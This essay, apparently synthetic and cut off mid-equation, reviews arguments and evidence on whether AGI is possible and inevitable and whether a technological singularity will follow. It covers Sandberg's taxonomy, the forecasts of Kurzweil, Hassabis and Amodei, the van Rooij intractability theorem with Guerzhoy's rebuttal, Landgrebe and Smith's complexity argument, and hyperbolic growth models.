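# The scientific evidence for the technological singularity and for the claim that artificial general intelligence is inevitable

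## What is being predicted, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so they can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The technological singularity is a transition in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier patterns of human affairs no longer hold.

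Some futurists, researchers and company heads predict that AGI must come and that runaway technological growth will follow. This prediction combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Machines may be capable of general intelligence even if nobody builds such a machine this century. Growth may accelerate for a while for reasons that have little to do with AI. AI may improve AI and then run out of improvements. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence for one claim to draw conclusions about another.

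### Where the idea comes from

The worry that machines might outthink people is older than the computer. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Anders Sandberg (2011) finds it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Olle Haggstrom (2026) recalls that Alan Turing speculated in a 1951 essay about the future of the technology he had helped to start.

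The term "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled them discussing how the ever faster progress of technology gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam recounted this in a single sentence and described neither a mechanism nor thinking machines.

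I. J. Good, a British statistician and computer scientist, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

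Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the technological singularity in a 1993 essay and gave dates for it. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such trials at computer speed would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, he argued, and people cannot foresee what would follow.

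### Nine meanings of one word

Ulam's sentence is about technology in general, Good's argument is about a feedback loop among machines, and Vinge added a limit on what anyone can foresee. Later writers added more senses of "singularity", and Sandberg sorted them into nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010).

| Meaning | What "singularity" refers to | Proponents Sandberg names |
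|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster and pulls the economy and society along | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute |
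| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from here | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance with artificial minds succeeding humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
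| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into slowdown | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | Few, if any |

In the inflexion-point sense, the singularity marks the start of a slowdown, which is nearly the reverse of the popular picture. Hardly anyone defends infinite progress, but the word "singularity" suggests it, and Sandberg complained that critics had dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed it involved a mathematical infinity. Even a single sense of the word, such as an intelligence explosion, could mean one system pulling ahead of everybody else on a computer's timescale or a whole economy changing over decades.

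Evidence for one of the nine need not support another. Suppose long records of population, economic output and inventions show that the rate of change has been rising for centuries. This supports accelerating change, but it is very little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, which would start when a machine became good enough at AI research to improve itself, an event that the records do not contain. Sandberg concluded that historical trend data can probably neither support nor dispute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For the same reason, a century of flat growth would not count against Good's argument.

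In the second example, by contrast, superintelligence could emerge without any acceleration, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, as Y(t) = a + bt. If the human level is 100 and the machine starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year, it passes the human level after 45 years and keeps improving at the same rate. People watching might still report a sudden leap. Following an idea of Yudkowsky's, Sandberg supposes that people notice differences near the human level much more sharply than differences far below it, so the machine's apparent intelligence grows like e^(a+bt), which stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Evidence of steady progress therefore does not refute the claim that superintelligence will emerge, nor does surprise at a new system show that progress is speeding up.

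*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) is a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank with Sandberg on its board. In it, Eden claims that all careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But the linear takeover has superintelligence without acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier steps in cosmic evolution did. If serious writers can accept two of these components without the third, each needs its own support. Eden is more persuasive when he reports that by 2009 it was still unclear which claims the critics were attacking. He also points out that "the singularity" may refer to artificial minds or to humans who have enhanced their own minds, which are very different events.

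The problem persists in 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) includes the declaration "We are in the Singularity" and, a few lines later, the statement that the industry has yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces more capable AI. These statements are consistent if "Singularity" means accelerating change, but not if it means an intelligence explosion. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect AGI to arrive through societies of interacting agents and liken this to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the origin of multicellular organisms. That is a phase transition in Sandberg's list, but they call it "the next intelligence explosion".

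### Possible, probable, inevitable

Claims about AGI also differ in strength. The weakest is that AGI is possible, which a sound argument or a single working example could establish. A stronger claim is that AGI is probable by some date, which requires evidence about speed and obstacles, and preferably a forecaster who has been right about similar things. The strongest claim is that AGI is inevitable, which requires ruling out everything that would stop its development, such as a disaster, a resource limit or a decision not to proceed. A good argument that minds are physical systems could help show that AGI is possible, but it would not rule out a treaty against building it.

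Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, uses wording near the strong end when he speaks of a "law of accelerating returns". In the 2001 formulation that Sandberg reproduces, every stage of an evolutionary process builds the tools for the next, technology continues biological evolution, and progress therefore speeds up exponentially. When one method exhausts its potential, a paradigm shift brings in another and growth continues. This makes the law hard to test, because a stalled technology can be taken as a sign that a shift is due. Kurzweil's statement of the law covers the pace of evolutionary processes, but not whether AGI will arrive whatever people do. In a later discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found growth equations that run to infinity hard to justify theoretically and was inclined to rule them out. He has dated his forecasts, so his position can safely be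 classed as "probable by a date", but these passages do not support classing it as "inevitable".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed his company's presentation at a developer conference in May 2026 by announcing that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In the interview behind Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". On that reading the statement cannot be false, because it only names the present, even though it sounds like a claim of inevitability. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he made it a forecast that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports a separate prediction with a date, that AGI could arrive in four years or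 even sooner. Two months later, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that nobody in the world knows for sure what will happen from here and that even the experts disagree, so he treats AGI as probable and soon, but not certain.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem "inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". His claim is about AI development in general, and it allows that the risks could prevent this outcome. He supports it by saying that powerful market forces drive the technology, and uses it to explain why his company talks mostly about risks. If the benefits will come anyway, effort does more good where the outcome is still open. *Dospívání technologie* (Amodei, 2026), the Czech translation of his essay *The Adolescence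 of Technology*, goes further and describes the transition that humanity is entering as both turbulent and inevitable, without an exception in the same sentence.

### What Sandberg himself claims

Sandberg's 2010 survey supports only conditional claims about rapid growth, although he often appears on lists of people who think the singularity is bound to happen. The finding he considers most solid is that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth. (Increasing returns means that when the growing quantity doubles, the amount it adds each year more than doubles, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising.) He also concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely if "mental capital", the capacity for skilled thought, becomes cheap to copy. That could happen through AI or through whole brain emulation, which means running a software model of a particular brain in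 enough detail that it behaves as the brain does. Sandberg does not assert that either condition will hold. He recommends watching for them, and says that progress towards AI or emulation might provide evidence for or against accelerating growth.

Sandberg is more critical of attempts to predict a singularity from history. Several writers have listed major turning points, measured the shrinking gaps between them and extrapolated to a date. Sandberg objects that the data are few and distorted by memory. Recent events have left more records and seem more dramatic to people who live close to them, so the gaps will seem to shrink whether or not change is accelerating. Writers can easily cherry-pick the turning points, knowingly or not, and those inclined to believe in a particular type of singularity are more likely to try models that behave that way. Sandberg observed the opposite bias among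 economists, who usually choose equations for their published growth models that rule out explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. In the 2011 abstract he called the usefulness of the data fits "debatable".

Most people now take the singularity to mean an intelligence explosion. This is the most consequential version of the idea, but in 2010 it had the least formal work behind it. In his survey, Sandberg reported "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought building such models might be the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, since it appears to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, or at least some bound on their growth.

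He also answered critics who said that the singularity assumes technological determinism. He replied that large trends can be stable even when the individual decisions behind them are not determined, as with population growth. But he allowed that technological progress might have enough freedom to depart from any simple model in unpredictable ways.

A search found no first-hand statement by Sandberg that AGI is inevitable. The interviewer David Hulme uses the word "inevitability" when introducing an undated interview with him, *When AI Takes Over*, writing that current trends suggest the inevitability of AI playing a much bigger role. In his answers, Sandberg is firm that AGI is possible, and does not think "there's anything a human mind can do that a machine cannot do". But he wants "an extremely broad probability distribution" for its arrival, which might take a decade, many decades or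 hundreds of years. He has also discussed the subject at length on podcasts, and may well have made a looser remark there. The programme notes to Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025) list a "2030 superintelligence scenario", which is a premise for discussion rather than a forecast, along with the physical bottlenecks of energy, data centres and waste heat.

Sandberg's most recent statement is more urgent. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay of 16 November 2026 for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, he tells Swedish decision-makers to take the warnings from Silicon Valley seriously and to plan for a radically different world. He writes that the AI companies do intend to build superintelligence, and that their use of AI to speed up AI research is bringing recursive self-improvement closer.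 That is a weaker claim than saying it is certain. He cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26 percent of its research projects in August 2026, up from one percent in January, but adds that the results are not necessarily much better, because it is easy to write needlessly long and inefficient code. He also says the risks do not depend on superintelligence being near, since people with harmful aims already use AI. *AI-forskaren*, a Swedish news summary in Omni, highlights his central question of how much more evidence society needs before it acts. He answers that by the time an incident is too big to ignore, it will probably be too late to step in.

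### What a test would look like

A question related to Sandberg's is what would count as evidence. Building AGI would confirm the claim that it will happen eventually, but no amount of waiting could refute the claim, because even if nobody has built AGI by 2100, someone still could later.

Each year without AGI does lower confidence that it will ever come, though very slowly. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that AGI will come at some point and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 300 years. After 30 years without it, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new confidence of (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1), or about 89 percent. After 150 years without it, the figure is still about 82 percent. By then, a forecast of AGI "within thirty years" would have failed 120 years earlier.

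Inevitability is even harder to establish, because the arrival of AGI would not confirm it. If AGI arrived in 2031, that would show that it was possible, but not that nothing could have prevented it. Its arrival would also be consistent with a forecast that had put the chance at 60 percent.

A prediction should be able to fail, which usually requires a date and a condition that outsiders can check. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) reports a definition of the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization before the middle of the century. The date helps, but people could still disagree in 2050 about whether a change was radical. Business Standard reports Hassabis's estimate that the impact of AGI could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The estimate gives no unit of impact, so it is hard to say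 what would contradict it. His "Einstein test", described in La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, is easier to check. It would give a model only the knowledge available in 1901 and test whether it could arrive at what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A system could clearly fail this test, but failure would not show that AGI in the ordinary sense was missing, because few people could have passed it and it is far stricter than matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

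A prediction based on a curve fitted to past data should be tested out of sample, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data. An out-of-sample test checks the model against data that played no part in building it, usually later data. For example, Sandberg's survey mentions one type of runaway curve that several authors found fitted the history of world population well, but population has not followed it since 1970.

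Probability forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of a hundred events should see about seventy of them occur. The arrival of the first AGI is a single event, so it can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. That evidence has to come from smaller, nearer-term questions, and applying it to AGI assumes that skill at those questions carries over. Calibration alone is also not enough. Sandberg's range, from a decade to hundreds of years, may be an honest report of what anyone knows, but it deserves little credit as a forecast because almost no outcome in a reader's lifetime could contradict it.

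A claim can fall short of these standards and still justify precaution. Preparing makes sense when p × L × r is greater than C, where p is the probability of the harm, L is its size, r is the share of it that preparation would avert and C is the cost of preparing. p does not have to be close to 1. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he finds an explosion credible enough to justify preparing now. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, grants that overconfident predictions are as old as the field but still wants people to take the danger seriously, as they would a future asteroid strike. Sandberg similarly told Hulme that safety work should assume an early date, whatever the real one is.

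The weak point in this reasoning is L, the size of the imagined loss. If L is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any precaution, and evidence about p stops mattering. That evidence matters again when someone has to choose between precautions. Hassabis has proposed asking developers to submit a model for testing 30 days before release, which would be a small burden and is easy to defend even if the danger is unlikely. Ord's preparations include a moratorium on superintelligence, which would also hold back whatever good such systems could do, so anyone considering it needs a much better idea of how likely the danger is.

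## Whether artificial general intelligence is possible at all

Humans have general intelligence, so some arrangement of matter can produce it. It is harder to establish whether a machine can. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so the case that it is possible rests mainly on three arguments. The first is that computers can simulate physical systems, and the brain is a physical system. The second is that evolution produced intelligence, so engineers can too. The third is that technicians could scan a brain and run it as software. Critics have responded with a mathematical proof that machines cannot feasibly learn to behave like people, and have also argued that no mathematics can adequately describe a mind.

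### The brain as a physical system

The physicalist argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would do the brain's intellectual work.

If all three are true, a computer could in principle match a person at cognitive tasks.

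The claim that the brain is physical is empirical, and a great deal of evidence supports it. Damage to particular regions removes particular abilities, and drugs alter thought. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, accept the claim and call their position a version of strict materialism.

The claim that computers can simulate any physical system is also empirical, but less secure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems and described a quantum computer that could. The principle is a conjecture about nature, supported by the success of computer simulation across physics and the lack of any confirmed counterexample.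 The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain may be an exception. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes his proposal as allowing that thought may be a computation, but one that no ordinary computer can perform. Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The usual reply is that people make mistakes, so they are not consistent formal systems.

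The last premise is mostly conceptual. A simulated calculation is still a real calculation, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that cognition is like calculation in this respect, so an emulation of cognition can be real cognition. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so the emulation would count as AGI even if it had no experiences.

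The argument's weakness is that it gives no practical way to build anything. By Landgrebe and Smith's count, a full quantum description of one brain would cover about 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody could measure all of that.

### What evolution did, and how lucky it was

The evolutionary argument starts from something that has already happened:

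1. Evolution produced general intelligence in humans without any foresight.
2. Engineers can produce what evolution produced, because they can plan ahead and skip steps.

The first premise is a biological finding supported by fossil and genetic evidence. The second generalises from cases such as flight and image formation, in which engineers have matched evolution. Landgrebe and Smith think engineers will never match it at making life. In a passage of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that Rapaport analyses, they argue that even the parts of an organism are too complex to model.

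The second premise also depends on how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. If evolution does so fairly reliably, a directed search should take much less effort than evolution did, but if intelligence was a fluke, evolution's success is little reason to expect engineers to succeed.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show how likely it is to evolve on a suitable planet. It might evolve on one such planet in ten, or on one in a million billion. If the universe has enough planets for it to happen somewhere in either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation determine what the observer sees.

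*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, addresses this objection by looking for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced by itself. The effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not in distant lineages such as those of octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a rudimentary nervous system, yet octopuses learn and solve puzzles. Crows use tools, although the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago. Such convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar abilities, suggests that the evolution of intelligent animals from ones with simple nervous systems does not depend on a rare accident. It is much weaker evidence about the further step to human-level intelligence,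 which no other lineage has reached.

Their other evidence is timing, based on a model by the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, and intelligence requires four steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than that. On the rare planets where all four happen in time, they will be a billion years apart on average. The first nervous systems on Earth appeared roughly 600 million years ago. If three of the four steps had come since then, the two gaps between them would have had to fit into 600 million years, which has only about a 7 percent chance in this model.

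A series of flukes between the first nerves and humans therefore looks unlikely, but a single fluke at the end, perhaps the origin of language, would fit the record, since observers should expect to find themselves soon after the last improbable step.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that treats a person's own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The rule strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. They concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives largely intact. Without the disputed rule, that conclusion seems right for crow-like intelligence but rather too strong for human intelligence.

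### Copying a brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which describes a route to AGI that would not require anyone to understand intelligence. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. A brain's abilities depend on its structure and activity at some level of detail coarser than individual molecules.
2. Instruments can record one brain at that level.
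3. Scientists can work out from the recording how each part behaves.
4. Computers can run the resulting model.

All four are empirical. The first matters most, because it would remove the problem of the 10^26 particles. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a hot-air balloonist, who does not need to follow the atoms of the gas. Models of firing neurons predict some behaviour, which is evidence that cells and their connections may be enough. But chemical processes inside and around the cells could also matter, and the computing power an emulation needs rises steeply with every finer level of detail.

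Progress in recording brains is easy to measure by the number of neurons mapped. Biologists published a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2024 a large collaboration published one of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many as the fly. The premise about interpretation has the least support. A wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning, and researchers had the worm's map for decades without being able to derive the animal's full behaviour from it.

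An emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain because, as Rapaport says, there is no generic brain. But AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability, so an emulation of any ordinary brain would qualify, as would a program that reached the same range without copying anyone's brain.

### A theorem about learning to be human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that AGI is possible in principle. They dispute that it is feasible, and cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", which he made after granting that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

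They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

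Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d. The bar is extremely low. With 128 possible behaviours, of which 8 are human-like, guessing succeeds 6.25 percent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², she needs a success rate of only 6.26 percent.

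Even this task, according to van Rooij and colleagues, is intractable. On standard assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies samples of an n-bit string x with a one-bit answer y and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that deciding which is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

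1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its samples to the method as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it does not, none exists.

This would solve every Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So the fast learning method cannot exist.

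Van Rooij and colleagues argue from this theorem that AGI is not inevitable. They treat building AGI as a search among possible programs, which is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a tractable way to carry it out. The theorem, they say, rules that out. They add that any system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because tractably making and joining the pieces would itself solve the intractable problem. In the Dutch-language trade publication Computable, van Rooij called creating AGI "impossible", a stronger claim than the theorem would justify even if it were entirely correct.

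The conclusion also applies poorly to AGI, which has to perform as well as people do but doesn't have to behave like them, as Dr. Ingenia's program does. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it often makes moves a person would not choose.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will show current AI systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations. But they also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If an AI's success always means that the test was too easy, no result can count against the prediction.

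### The gap in the proof

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches engineering at the University of Toronto, points out a more basic problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The argument uses the letter D in two senses. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The meaning changes when the proof gives the puzzle's samples to the learning method. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on an arbitrary puzzle, and then no contradiction follows. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but computer scientists have known roughly the same result since the 1980s.

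Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Every step still holds, so classifying those photographs should be intractable too. Another of Guerzhoy's examples addresses the possible objection that ImageNet is a narrow task of fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex. The task is to learn whether an image is on average brighter or darker than a middle grey. This stays easy however large the image gets, but the proof would make it intractable as well.

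The mistake is to infer that a particular case is difficult because the general problem is. Finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, but easy when all the towns lie along one road. Human behaviour has much structure, such as grammar and the rules of chess, that a learning method can exploit. This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every possible distribution may make it much harder.

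Van Rooij has stressed that D is not wholly arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to generate the samples. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows distributions full of gibberish that no human would produce, as well as the output of cryptographic functions designed to defeat this kind of learning. He also considers a possible repair to the argument, that part of human behaviour may be unlearnable because people can follow algorithms that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs alone. But people generally carry out long algorithms on paper, and the written steps would make learning easier. An engineer could hide the steps, or the secret key to a cipher, but an AI that cannot guess a hidden key is not failing at something people can do.

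A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best at every problem, but the networks that learned ImageNet had a structure that suited images. There may be no structure that suits general intelligence, or nobody may ever find it. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. The journal that published the theorem published his rebuttal in 2026.

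In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy connects this dispute with evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth and a selection effect explains why anyone is here to notice. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but he would sooner doubt them than accept the second explanation. He overlooks a point he made himself in the rebuttal, that intractability describes a whole family of problems, while evolution had to solve only one, which may have been easy.

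### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith want to establish more than van Rooij does, namely that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Their argument runs:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

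They conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

The formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Across many gamblers, average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single gambler who keeps playing typically loses about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake has an expected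 value of about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

Machine learning fits a model to past data and relies on new data coming from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and good results on past data guarantee nothing about the future. Shifting data are a known weakness of machine learning, but a system can work without such a guarantee. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and forecasts of tomorrow's weather are useful. Non-ergodicity cannot by itself make a system impossible to model mathematically, because Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and can be described completely with two numbers and a coin. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, so they need to show that some other property makes those systems impossible to model.

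They give three answers to the physicalist argument. The first, which is correct, is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. The second is that the principle assumes someone has the equations and the starting state, and that nobody can get these for a brain. This is a serious objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to modelling it at the level of cells or building something that works differently. The third is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single path through life and could not forecast an open environment. People cannot forecast it either, and a simulation that coped with surprises as well as the original person did would be as intelligent as that person.

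Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. They point out that the theorems assume there is a fixed function to find and do not show that training will find the right network. Both points are correct, and they make the theorems poor evidence that AGI is coming, though not evidence that it is impossible.

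Landgrebe and Smith also address the objection that AI systems already score highly on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They reply that test questions leak into training data, that developers aim at the tests, and that some tests are faulty. OpenAI, for example, found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited in one well-known programming test. They concede that these faults make high scores weak evidence for AGI but do not show that AGI is impossible. They also predict that continually renewed tests kept out of training data will show that machines cannot handle anything absent from their training material. That prediction could prove wrong, and they admit that models already make measurable, if more modest, progress on such tests.

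Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed Landgrebe and Smith's book in 2023. He points out that saying mathematicians "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that they don't know how to or that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith claim it is logically impossible and compare it to the halting problem. Turing proved that nobody can solve that problem by writing a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only evidence that current methods fall short and the opinion of eminent physicists that no better mathematics will come, to which he replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

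Better mathematics may never arrive, and the mere chance of it would be a weak reason to expect AGI. Rapaport's other objection does not depend on it. Landgrebe and Smith require a perfect model, and AGI may not need one. Engineers cannot compute turbulence exactly, but they still build machines that work in it. People also get by with partial and often mistaken pictures of the world. The 2026 restatement does not mention the review, and its definition of intelligence makes Landgrebe and Smith's argument harder to defend. It defines intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. As materialists, they must accept that some physical mechanism does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They have not shown that engineers could never build another such mechanism.

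### In principle, with present methods and by a date

None of these objections rules out AGI in principle, and the critics concede more than their titles suggest. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation. Landgrebe and Smith say that their thesis, that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice, is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. The case for possibility is still not a proof. Someone who thinks, like Penrose, that the brain does something no ordinary computer can do can consistently reject it, but has to assume physics for which nobody has found experimental support.

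Much less is settled about present methods. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models, when stated precisely, are about learnability. A network could represent the ability in question but might not be able to learn it from a feasible amount of data. No theorem currently establishes whether human abilities can be learned this way, so the evidence has to come from building and testing systems. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

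The arguments that AGI is possible do not establish when it will be built. The physicalist argument is as compatible with AGI in ten thousand years as with AGI next year, and the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took do not indicate how long engineers will need. For brain emulation, people can track the number of neurons mapped, but there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for the harder work of inferring what each cell does. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that nothing like a human mind will appear in the next few decades, but their claim depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour, which they have not shown.

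## How growth equations produce a singularity

AGI could be possible without leading to runaway growth. The mathematical case that growth could run away rests largely on one equation. Let X be a quantity that helps to produce more of itself, such as knowledge, and let X' be the amount it grows per year. Then

X' = gX^φ.

The constant g scales the growth rate, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly X feeds back into its own growth. Sandberg takes the equation from the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, and several of the singularity models in his survey behave like it.

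### Three kinds of growth

Doubling X multiplies its yearly growth by 2^φ. If φ is 1, yearly growth also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as X grows. If φ is above 1, returns are increasing and the percentage rate rises as X grows, which produces hyperbolic growth.

To find X at a later time t, divide both sides by X^φ and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes since the start, when X was X0. For any φ other than 1, the result is

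X^(1−φ) = X0^(1−φ) − (φ−1)gt.

For φ = 1 it is ordinary exponential growth, X = X0e^(gt). When φ is above 1, the right-hand side of the longer equation shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time

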